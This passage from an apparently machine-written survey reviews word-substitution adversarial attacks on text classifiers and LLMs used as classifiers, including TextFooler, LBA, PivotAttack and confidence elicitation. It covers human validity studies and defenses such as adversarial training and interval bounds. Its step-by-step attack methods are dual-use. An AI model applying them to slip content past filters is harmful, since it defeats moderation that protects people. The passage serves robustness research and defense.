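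The word-similarity minimum accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with a sentence-similarity minimum of 0.98 and a grammar check. Removing the grammar checker had little effect, probably because the other constraints already excluded most of the edits it would have rejected.

This test measures how many attacks each constraint blocks, not how well it separates good edits from bad ones. Morris and colleagues did not have people rate the texts produced without each constraint. Hauser and colleagues found that a minimum of 0.9 also blocks some replacements that people accept, so the success rates in the table probably understate how often a valid edit exists.

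Hauser and colleagues tried looser settings and always compared the edited text with the original. With minimum similarities of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of AG News items and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. Raising them to 0.8 and 0.9 reduced success to 7.5% and 11.1%. The estimate of BERT's robustness thus depends heavily on the thresholds, and no human ratings show which of these settings is right.

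### How often people keep the original label

Several later studies also asked people to label edited texts. The table shows how often the human label matched the correct one, except in the rows from Jin and colleagues, which show how often people gave the original and edited versions the same label.

| Study | Texts | Unedited | Edited by TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Film-review sentences | – | 92% |
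| Jin and colleagues | SNLI sentence pairs | – | 85% |
| Shao and colleagues | IMDB film reviews | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Shao and colleagues | Pairs of questions (QQP) | 85.0% | 71.5% |
| Mozes and colleagues | IMDB film reviews | – | 93% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and business reviews | 88.8% | 85.9% |

Jin and colleagues' original finding holds up well for sentiment. People also mislabel some unedited reviews, so TextFooler's edits add only a few percentage points to the error rate. The evidence is worse for tasks that depend on exact meaning. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to decide whether both questions mean the same thing. Three workers labelled each pair, and the majority label was right 13.5 percentage points less often after TextFooler's edits. Shao and colleagues mostly blame poor synonyms, such as "mechanised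 engineer" for "mechanical engineer". This replacement would hardly affect the sentiment of a review, but it can change whether two questions mean the same thing.

The choice of attack matters at least as much as the task. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people, far more than most earlier studies, and tested nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant saw edited texts from every attack, mixed with unedited ones. Across all nine attacks, participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the edited texts. The rates for individual attacks were:

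| Attack | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| IGA (genetic algorithm) | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues (greedy search) | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| FGA (faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues) | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Zang and colleagues (HowNet) | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

BAE and CLARE both use masked language models and rely on sentence encoders to preserve the meaning. After their edits, people could identify the original sentiment barely better than by random guessing, which would be right half the time. Many of the two attacks' successes in this study were therefore probably not classifier errors. Text edited by the four attacks at the top did not differ significantly from unedited text.

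Mozes and colleagues obtained a higher figure, 82%, for two of the weaker attacks, BAE and the HowNet attack. They used only full-length IMDB reviews, which usually contain other evidence of the reviewer's opinion, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues also used single sentences. Raters still gave the most negative score possible to the review in which "neatest" replaced "dullest". Mozes and colleagues also averaged several ratings of each text, which reduces the effect of one careless rater.

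Xu and colleagues asked people about paraphrase quality, naturalness and sentiment separately, for three attacks at two levels of strength. TextFooler did best overall, and its stronger attacks produced text that people found slightly more natural than the originals. Xu and colleagues concluded that all the methods tend to sacrifice the original sentiment to make the attack succeed. But in their results, agreement with the original sentiment rose for HotFlip and TextFooler as those attacks became stronger. The study had only 50 edited texts for each attack at each level.

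### The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid

Hauser and colleagues give a much harsher estimate than any of the labelling studies. They count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it preserves the meaning, with an average human score of at least 5 out of 7. If p is the share of replacements that reach this score, and q(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, the valid share is approximately

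Σᵢ q(i) · pⁱ.

TextFooler's p was 0.24, so an edit with one replacement is valid 24% of the time, and an edit with three is valid 0.24³, or 1.4%, of the time. Across all successful attacks, the estimated share of valid edits was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the quality of one replacement is independent of the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues believe this makes the estimates too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. But if some texts are easier to edit well than others, good replacements will cluster in those texts, which is a reason to expect more valid attacks than the formula predicts.

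The 4% figure and the 84% to 93% label agreement in sentiment tasks differ mainly because they are based on different definitions of validity. An attack on a long review can include several poor synonyms and leave the sentiment intact. Such an attack fails the test used by Hauser and colleagues, but the classifier's new label is still wrong.

### Whether people can write better substitutions

People might choose better substitute words than automatic attacks do. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. The workers saw the classifier's confidence after each change and had to make at least 15 attempts per review. They changed the classifier's label on 86% of reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, and on 48.8% when told to preserve both. Other people judged that only 58% of the successes in the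 second condition kept the original sentiment.

Multiplying the two rates shows that the workers successfully edited about 28% of reviews while keeping the sentiment, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. Among these edits, the workers' texts were not significantly more natural than those of any automatic attack, but they contained fewer new grammatical errors than most. LanguageTool found that 35% of the workers' texts had more errors than the original, compared with 57% of TextFooler's and 92% of BAE's.

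Mozes and colleagues suggest that single-word replacement may be too restrictive even for people, and that editing whole phrases would work better. The comparison may also be unfair to the workers, who needed only 10.9 queries on average for a successful edit that kept the sentiment, while TextFooler used 515 and the HowNet attack about 141,000. Seeing the classifier's confidence may also have tempted the workers to change the sentiment, since that is the easiest way to change the label.

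### Which similarity measure matches human judgment

Human ratings are too slow for use during an attack, so the choice of automatic measure matters. Michel, Li and colleagues, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), compared three measures from machine translation. BLEU counts the runs of words that two texts share, METEOR also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, and chrF counts shared runs of characters. The researchers edited one to three words in each of 900 French sentences. French speakers then compared each edited sentence with its original and rated the pair from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning and well-formed). The researchers also collected ratings for pairs of English translations.

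| Measure | Correlation with ratings, French | Correlation with ratings, English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

chrF's lead over METEOR was statistically significant only in French. A third of the French edits swapped letters within words, which favours a character-based measure like chrF, but chrF also did best on edits that replaced words with their neighbours. The correlations are moderate, and as a filter chrF can miss edits that reverse the meaning, such as changing "expensive" to "inexpensive", because the two words share most of their characters.

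Michel and colleagues did not test sentence encoders, so their result doesn't show that chrF is better than the filters in TextFooler or BAE. Xu and colleagues found that encoder similarity generally agreed with people's judgements of paraphrases, while BLEU gave high scores to HotFlip edits that people considered poor paraphrases. In Hauser and colleagues' ratings, acceptance rose with both word and sentence similarity. The similarity measures are therefore informative on average, but an attack searches for the individual cases where they fail. Using them as a check is also circular when the victim model is itself a similarity metric.

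Michel and colleagues propose a score that weighs the damage to the output against the damage to the input. If s is the similarity between the original and edited inputs, and d is the proportional drop in the quality of the translation, an attack succeeds when

s + d > 1.

A score above 1 means that the translation lost more meaning than the input did. For one French-to-English model, swapping letters averaged 1.10, unrestricted word replacement 1.00, and replacing words with synonym-like nearest neighbours 0.93. By this standard, the nearest-neighbour edits harmed the original sentences more than the translations.

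### When an attacker needs natural text

Edited text can keep its label and still look strange. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants identified 60.3% of the edited texts as altered by a computer. Morris and colleagues found that people flagged 57.0% of TextFooler's film-review sentences as altered, along with 18.6% of the originals. Accuracy across edited and original sentences was 69.2% for TextFooler and 58.8% for TFAdjusted, compared with 50% for guessing.

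Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that text this suspicious poses little threat in practice, because fake news and phishing messages have to get past an automatic filter and then persuade a person, who may notice the awkward wording. One published attack on a fake-news detector changed names in a story and produced "Donald Hobo". A detector might miss the edited story, but few readers would believe it. The argument is plausible, but the study measured whether people noticed edits, not whether they believed the texts.

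Morris and colleagues describe a case where an attack doesn't need natural wording. People who download an illegally copied document may know that the uploader altered it to avoid detection, and they don't mind as long as they can still understand it. Natural wording is also unnecessary if no person reads the text before a program acts on it, or if a developer only wants to find a model's mistakes. Nonsense triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes" are useful for finding those mistakes.

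In these cases the text doesn't have to read naturally, but the attacker still has to preserve the property the model is supposed to detect. If an edit turns an abusive message into a harmless one, a filter that lets it through has worked correctly, whether or not anyone reads the message.

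## Searching for the combination of substitutions that works

Candidate sets and filters determine which edited texts an attacker may use. The attacker still has to find one that changes the victim model's output, and there are far too many to test them all. If each of W words has T candidates, each word can stay the same or take one of T new forms. Leaving out the original text, this gives

(T + 1)^W − 1

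edited texts. For a 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, that is about 1.4 × 10³⁴. A computer that tested a billion texts per second would need more than 10¹⁷ years.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best replacements is NP-hard in general, even for some mathematically simple classifiers, so no known method finds them quickly for every victim model. Attackers therefore use search methods that usually find a working edit quickly but can miss one that exists.

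### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler relies on the observation that a few words usually have most of the influence on a classifier's answer. To find them, it ranks the words by deleting each in turn, as in the "films" example. Let F_Y(X) be the victim's confidence in the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖wᵢ be the text without word i. If the label stays the same, the word's importance is

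Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ).

If the deletion changes the label to Z, the rise in confidence in Z is added:

Iᵢ = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X)].

The attack then goes through the words in ranked order and queries the victim with every candidate that passes the filters. If any candidates change the label, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the victim's confidence in the correct label, if any lowers it, and moves to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

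Here is an example with made-up probabilities. A classifier labels "A slow and tedious film" negative with a confidence of 0.92.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| and | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| tedious | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| film | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Deleting "tedious" changes the label, so its importance is (0.92 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.08) = 0.94. The attack starts with this word and tries "boring" (0.95), "tiresome" (0.70) and "wearisome" (0.61). None of them changes the label, so it keeps "wearisome", which gives the lowest confidence, and moves on to "slow". With "wearisome" in place, replacing "slow" with "gradual" gives 0.57, "sluggish" 0.44 and "unhurried" 0.38. The last two change the label. "Unhurried" lowers the confidence further, but if the sentence encoder rates the version with "sluggish" as closer to the original,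 the attack returns "A sluggish and wearisome film", which the classifier labels positive.

The attack takes 12 queries: one for the original sentence, five for the deletions and six for the candidates. It never checks whether "tiresome" or the original "tedious" would have worked alongside "sluggish".

Jin and colleagues reported these results against BERT in 2019:

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Queries per text |
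|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news stories | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 4,403 |

The attack uses about eight queries per word on the shortest texts and five on the longest. Only one query per word tests a deletion, so most of the queries test candidate substitutes. BERT was harder to attack than the smaller networks. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0% with 524 queries per review. These figures were obtained with TextFooler's original filters, which let through many edits that change the meaning.

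### Greedy, beam and population searches

TextFooler ranks the words only once, before it changes anything. An ordinary greedy search tests every candidate at every position, makes the best replacement, and then tests the remaining positions again. Retesting accounts for how earlier replacements affect later ones, but the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length.

Beam search keeps the b best edited texts at each step, so a replacement that looks second best at first can still be part of the final edit. With b = 1, beam search is the same as greedy search.

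The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues starts with 60 edited texts, each with one word changed. In each round, it selects pairs of texts, favouring those that most reduce the victim's confidence in the correct label. It combines each pair into a new text with some words from each, then replaces another randomly chosen word with the best available substitute. The best text passes to the next round unchanged. The search ends after 20 rounds if no text has changed the victim's prediction.

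Zang and colleagues used particle swarm optimization for their HowNet attack. This method also works on 60 texts at once, but it keeps a record of each text's best earlier version. In each round, it makes a randomly chosen substitution in each text, then mixes in words from that text's best earlier version and from the best version of any text so far.

Yoo and colleagues give formulas for how each method's query count grows, where p is the number of texts and g is the number of rounds. The last column applies these formulas to 20 words with 50 candidates each.

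| Search method | Growth in queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked once | W·T | 1,000 |
| Greedy | W²·T | 20,000 |
| Genetic algorithm (p = 60, g = 20) | g·p·T | 60,000 |
| Beam search (b = 8) | b·W²·T | 160,000 |
| Particle swarm (p = 60, g = 20) | g·p·W·T | 1,200,000 |

These numbers only indicate the scale of a long search. Most attacks use far fewer queries, because filters remove many candidates and the search stops at the first success.

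### When greedy search comes close to the best edit

Greedy search tests one replacement at a time, so it can fail when two words matter only in combination. Suppose a review calls a film both "tedious" and "boring". Replacing either word alone may barely affect the classifier, because the other still indicates a negative review, but replacing both may change the label.

Lei and colleagues studied when greedy search avoids this problem. For a set S of positions, let f(S) be the highest score for the attacker's chosen label that replacements at those positions can produce. The function f is submodular if each extra position brings diminishing returns. That is, for any sets A ⊆ B and any position i outside B,

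f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B).

The substitutions for "tedious" and "boring" violate this condition, because replacing the second word raises the score more once the first has changed. If the condition holds and the attacker may change at most m words, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This doesn't guarantee a successful attack. If the score were the probability of the wrong label and the best combination of substitutions reached 0.7, greedy search might reach only 0.44, which is too low to change the label when there are two classes.

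Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network without its final softmax layer, with non-overlapping windows of words and no negative output weights, in which no permitted replacement lowers any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function. BERT meets neither set of conditions. The proof also assumes a stronger search than most attacks use, because under the definition of f(S), the attacker can choose all the replacements in S again whenever a position is added.

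Their own attack handles interactions by using the gradient to select five words and then testing combinations of replacements for them. Against a small convolutional network on Yelp reviews, it succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a search that changed one word at a time, and took about a quarter as long. This network randomly switched off some of its units on every run, which makes the effect of a single replacement hard to measure. The advantage may be smaller against a model whose output doesn't vary between runs.

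### How much the search method matters

To compare search methods fairly, Yoo and colleagues ran them with the same candidates, filters and victim models, and with no limit on queries. These are their results for BERT on Yelp reviews:

| Search method | Success, word vectors | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
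| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search (b = 8) | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they probably understate the cost of attacking every text.

With HowNet candidates, particle swarm used 171 times as many queries as TextFooler's ranked search, and its success rate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Changing the candidates and filters had a much larger effect. The same ranked search succeeded on 33.7% of reviews with word-vector candidates and 91.9% with HowNet candidates.

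HowNet's longer candidate lists explain only part of this difference, because the two attacks also used different filters. Both required the same part of speech and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 between the original and edited texts. The word-vector attack also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one. The same threshold blocked most attacks when Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters.

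The search method matters more for some short texts. On film-review sentences with HowNet candidates, ranked search succeeded 53.6% of the time with 59 queries, while ordinary greedy search succeeded 78.6% of the time with 214. Particle swarm reached 82.4% with 2,039 queries. On the even shorter SNLI pairs with word-vector candidates, ordinary greedy search succeeded slightly more often than ranked search. It also needed only 7 queries instead of 22, because ranked search uses a query for every word before it tests any candidates.

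A more thorough search can also find smaller edits. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods, all using HowNet candidates, on the Yelp reviews where every method succeeded. Beam search changed 2.4% of the words, compared with 5.1% for ranked search and 6.1% for particle swarm. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranked search for longer texts if the number of queries matters.

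In this benchmark, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 tests and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues also suggest that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, which would explain why simple greedy searches do well.

Morris and colleagues used a similar comparison to explain why Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic algorithm. The difference came from TextFooler's looser constraints, not its greedy search. With TextFooler's constraints applied to both, the genetic algorithm had a slightly higher success rate (95.0% against 91.1%) but used over 40 times as many queries. Its success rate was also higher under TFAdjusted's stricter constraints (12.0% against 10.6%), but it needed 4,432 queries instead of 27.

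### Searching when only the label is visible

In a hard-label attack, the attacker can't rank words as TextFooler does, because deleting one word rarely changes the label. Most hard-label attacks therefore begin by replacing words at random until the label changes. They then restore as many of the original words as they can while keeping the wrong label, and look for replacements that bring the text closer to the original.

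In 2020, Maheshwary and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for this last stage and considered only texts that still fooled the victim. HydraText, an evolutionary search by Liu and colleagues, can also consider texts that don't fool it. HydraText treats fooling the victim, changing few words and staying similar to the original as separate objectives, and can use either the victim's scores or its labels.

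LBA, a 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, starts with the same random replacements but tries to avoid wasting queries on poor edits. At each step, it picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym there. It rates the resulting text x′ against the original x with

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x).

A is higher if changes at that position have often appeared in successful edits earlier in the attack. Q combines sentence similarity, the reduction in changed words since the start, grammar and perplexity, with weights of 0.25, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.10. LBA then compares x′ with the current text x* by computing

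α = min(1, π(x′)g(x* | x′) / (π(x*)g(x′ | x*))),

where g is a correction based on each text's similarity to the original. The higher α is, the more likely LBA is to accept the proposal. This is adapted from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution.

LBA saves queries by sending the victim model only the proposals it has accepted. Unlike TextFooler, it can change the same position more than once. Because acceptance is partly random, LBA sometimes moves to a lower-rated text, which can help it escape a local optimum.

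With 50 queries per film-review sentence, LBA changed BERT's label 90.7% of the time. The other hard-label attacks had the same success rate because Guo and colleagues gave them all the same random start, but LBA changed fewer words, 14.0% compared with 21.6% for the best of the others. On IMDB reviews with 400 queries, the figures were 4.2% and 14.1%.

TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of the same film-review sentences with 50 queries, even though it had access to BERT's scores. Ranking the words alone uses about 20 of those queries. TextFooler also has stricter filters, while the random start can keep replacing words until the label changes, which often damages the meaning. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of texts that LBA had edited in a test allowing 100 queries per film-review sentence and 700 per IMDB review. Their labels matched the original sentiment for 90.6% of IMDB reviews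 but only 70.4% of film-review sentences.

### Looking for words that work together

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead of a heavily edited one. It looks for a small set of words that keeps the victim model's label stable. To test a set, it repeatedly masks other words at random and records how often the label stays the same. It adds words to the set until this share passes 85%. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", for example, "great" isn't enough by itself, but "great" and "character" together are. The attack then replaces the words in the set with neighbours from counter-fitted vectors.

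Testing every possible set thoroughly would take too many queries, so PivotAttack uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which concentrates queries on the sets whose ranking is still uncertain. In theory, this algorithm limits how far the chosen set can fall short of the best one. But the settings that Liang and colleagues report give almost no guarantee, only that the set's share is within 90 percentage points of the best with a probability of at least 15%.

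In the experiments, PivotAttack's method of choosing the set of words had a modest benefit over choosing it at random. Against a small recurrent network, with 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 50.6% of film-review sentences using its own method and on 46.0% using random sets.

The two 2026 papers report very different results for the same earlier method, LeapAttack. Guo and colleagues measured a success rate of 93.6% and Liang and colleagues 37.6%, both with 100 queries per film-review sentence against BERT. The edits changed 17.0% of the words in the first test and 5.0% in the second. The main reason for the different results is probably that Liang and colleagues limited how many words could change, though the papers also used different copies of BERT.

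### Large language models as classifiers

An attacker who can't see a large language model's scores can ask the model how confident it is. The attack in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) does this with two prompts, one to get several guesses at the label and one to get a confidence rating for each guess, from "Lowest" to "Highest". The attack converts the ratings into points and uses each label's share of the points as an estimate of its probability. It then tries synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words and keeps the synonyms that lower the estimate for the current label.

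In one example, Llama 3 labelled a film review positive, with an estimated probability of 0.13 for "negative". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised this probability to 0.33, and then replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78 and changed the label. The new label is not clearly wrong, though, because "a blithely serious heed at young women" no longer contains the word that praised the film.

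The attack succeeded on 19.7% of film-review sentences against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about twice the rate of the best hard-label method in the comparison. Successful attacks needed 26 queries on average, while the hard-label methods needed 83 or more. But a query for 20 guesses takes longer to answer, and the full test took 17.5 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for TextHoaxer, one of the hard-label methods.

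"Self-Fool Word Sub", in which the model itself rewrites the text without any search, succeeded on at most 3.6% of texts in any test, so asking a language model for synonyms was not enough on its own.

The next table compares the three papers' results on short film reviews. The query figures are limits for LBA and PivotAttack, and averages over successful attacks for confidence elicitation.

| Victim model | Attack | Queries | Attack success rate | Words changed |
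|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | LBA | 50 | 89.6% | 14.9% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | LBA | 50 | 96.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o model | LBA | 50 | 71.7% | 19.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | PivotAttack | 100 | 62.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | PivotAttack | 100 | 44.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | PivotAttack | 100 | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Confidence elicitation | 26 | 19.7% | At most 5 words |
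| Mistral, 7 billion | Confidence elicitation | 25 | 17.9% | At most 5 words |

The highest success rates come from LBA, which has no fixed limit on how much it can change. The victim models also differ, so the table doesn't show how much of a success rate is due to a strong attack and how much to a weak victim. The volunteers who checked LBA's edits saw only those made against BERT, so it is unclear how many of its successes against the larger models were valid. In one published example, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks" and "prompt" to "expeditious" in a favourable restaurant review. Llama 2 wrongly labelled the edited review negative, but any human reader would notice the edit.

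Longer reviews were harder to attack. On Yelp, LBA succeeded on 63.1% of reviews against Llama 2 and 50.7% against GPT-4o, with 200 queries each. PivotAttack succeeded on 39.8% against Gemma and 16.1% against Qwen.

PivotAttack's highest success rate, 93.5%, is its least informative. It comes from attacks on Qwen using questions from Yahoo Answers, where the task is to assign each question one of ten topics. Qwen labelled only 23.7% of these questions correctly before the attack. Liang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of examples that end up misclassified, so it is unclear whether questions that Qwen had already got wrong count as successes. Even if they don't, a small edit would probably be enough to change many of the correct answers of a model this inaccurate.

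Fine-tuning Qwen for each task raised its accuracy on Yahoo questions to 64.0% and reduced PivotAttack's success rate to 46.2%. On Yelp reviews, fine-tuning reduced the success rate from 16.1% to 3.9%, below the 9.7% that PivotAttack achieved against BERT. Much of the weakness in these small language models therefore came from using them without training them for the task. None of the models attacked in these tests is a current frontier model.

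## Training, guarantees and detection based on a candidate set

With a fixed candidate set, "robust to synonyms" means that the model gives the correct label to every text in S(x), the product of the candidate sets for the words of x. A single wrong label refutes this claim, but proving it by testing every text is rarely possible. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per IMDB film review, and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

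The sets also have to stay the same during the attack. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues checks each new word against the text as edited so far, so one substitution can allow or rule out others. Jia and colleagues instead made each word's set depend only on the original text.

### Adversarial training

The simplest defense is to attack a model's own training texts, add the altered texts that fool it to the training data with their original labels, and retrain it. Jin and colleagues reported that this made models more robust to TextFooler, but Alzantot and colleagues found no effect.

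Morris and colleagues repeated the test with BERT and 9,595 film-review sentences. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from them, and the stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. They trained five models on each version of the data, then attacked all of them again. Neither set of examples changed robustness significantly. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unedited text, perhaps because the original labels no longer fit many of them. Robustness varied a lot between training runs, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement.

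The examples in this procedure exploit the old model's errors, and the retrained model may have new ones. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) instead attacked the current model on every batch of training texts, which requires a fast attack. Their Geometry Attack uses the gradient to pick a word and takes candidate replacements from BERT. It discards candidates whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.5 with the original word's, and keeps the one that moves the text's vector furthest in the harmful direction.

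They combined this with contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The model learns to give a text and its edited version similar vectors, and to give other texts different ones. If z is the text's vector, z′ the edited version's, and z₀, z₁, … the vectors in a comparison list that includes z′, training minimizes

−log [ exp(z·z′/τ) / Σₖ exp(z·zₖ/τ) ],

where τ is a constant. Afterwards they trained the model on labelled texts as usual. The table shows attack success rates against BERT on IMDB:

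| Training | Geometry Attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 54.0% |
| Contrastive, then ordinary | 84.2% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial | 51.4% | 75.3% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| Contrastive, then adversarial | 48.7% | 74.4% | 77.6% | 31.8% |

Adversarial training helped far more here than in the earlier studies. On AG News, it cut TextFooler's success rate from 87.6% to 25.1%. Accuracy on unedited reviews stayed within half a point of 92.3%. Adding contrastive learning to adversarial training gained only 1 to 3 points on IMDB, which is weak evidence that it helps, given how much robustness can vary between runs. Its main advantage is that it can use unlabelled text.

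Other methods perturb word vectors during training instead of replacing words. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists results for several of these on IMDB. After a TextFooler attack, ordinary BERT classified 10.3% of reviews correctly, compared with 29.0% for BERT trained with FreeLB and 45.3% for BERT trained with its successor, FreeLB++. Researchers have also used adversarial training on rankers and reward models. None of these results guarantees that a model will withstand an attack.

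### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a guarantee. Jia and colleagues adapted it from image recognition to text, as did *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). The defender computes a range that must contain the network's outputs for all permitted texts, instead of running the network on each one.

Suppose one position can hold "film", "movie" or "picture", and their vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The smallest box around them lets each number x₁ and x₂ run from 1 to 2. Now let a linear layer compute

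h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂.

A linear sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the low end of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the high end. It is highest when these are reversed. So h₁ lies between 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, and h₂ lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 1 = 1. With several words, each word has its own box, and the same arithmetic covers every combination at once.

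The box already includes points that match no word, such as (2, 1). A second layer makes the problem worse. Let the network's final score be

s = h₁ − 2·max(0, h₂) − 1,

with the label positive when s is above 0. "Film" scores 1, "movie" 3 and "picture" 2, so the label is positive for all three. But max(0, h₂) has a range of 0 to 1, so the propagated range for s runs from 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 to 4 − 0 − 1 = 3. It includes negative scores, and the defender can't certify the label.

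The value −1 is impossible even inside the box, because it needs h₁ = 2, which occurs only at (1, 1), and h₂ = 1, which occurs only at (2, 1). The lowest score in the box is 0. IBP's bound is too loose because the method treats the outputs of each layer as if they varied independently. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) note in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that the bounds can loosen exponentially with depth, which makes the method a poor fit for deep models such as BERT. A loose bound may fail to certify a robust prediction, but it never certifies a fragile one.

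Jia and colleagues tightened the bounds by training the network to minimize

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst loss.

They began with boxes shrunk to a single point and gradually enlarged them while raising κ. They also trained a layer that reshapes the word vectors so that each word's candidates fill their box more evenly. Their small networks reached 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. Ordinary training gave 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI, and adding edited texts to the training data gave 35% and 71%.

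Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) lowers accuracy on unedited text. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, it reduced a small recurrent network's accuracy from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo Answers.

### Randomized smoothing

Another kind of guarantee treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any depth. The defender makes many versions of the input by randomly replacing words with substitutes, then returns the label the network predicts most often.

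A defender might replace each word with one drawn at random from that word's list of ten. If an attacker swaps one word for another whose list shares nine of those ten, the random versions of the two texts follow distributions that overlap by 90%, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 10 percentage points. In a two-label task, a label with 90% of the vote still wins after three such replacements, because it keeps at least 60%. SAFER, a 2020 method by Ye and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to synonym lists. The defender can only estimate the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

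Zhao and colleagues add the noise to a vector for the whole text. If the two leading labels have average probabilities p₁ and p₂ under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the winner can't change while the vector moves by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 1.28. It remains to show that no permitted substitution moves the vector that far, and for this they use IBP on a shallow encoder, where the bounds are still tight. The deep part of the model comes after the noise and needs no interval bounds. This method certified the correct label for 76.5% of IMDB reviews, 7.2 points more than the next best method they tested.

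### Growth bounds and S-GBT

Bouri and Saoud instead penalize a network's sensitivity to any change in its input. Each entry Mᵢⱼ of their growth bound matrix (GBM) is an upper limit on how fast output i can change with input j, anywhere in the input space. If a substitution changes the input by δ, output i changes by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. They add the sum of the limits Mᵢⱼ to the training loss.

*S-GBT*, published in June 2026 by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. With Tᵢⱼₖ as those limits, its bound on the change in output i is

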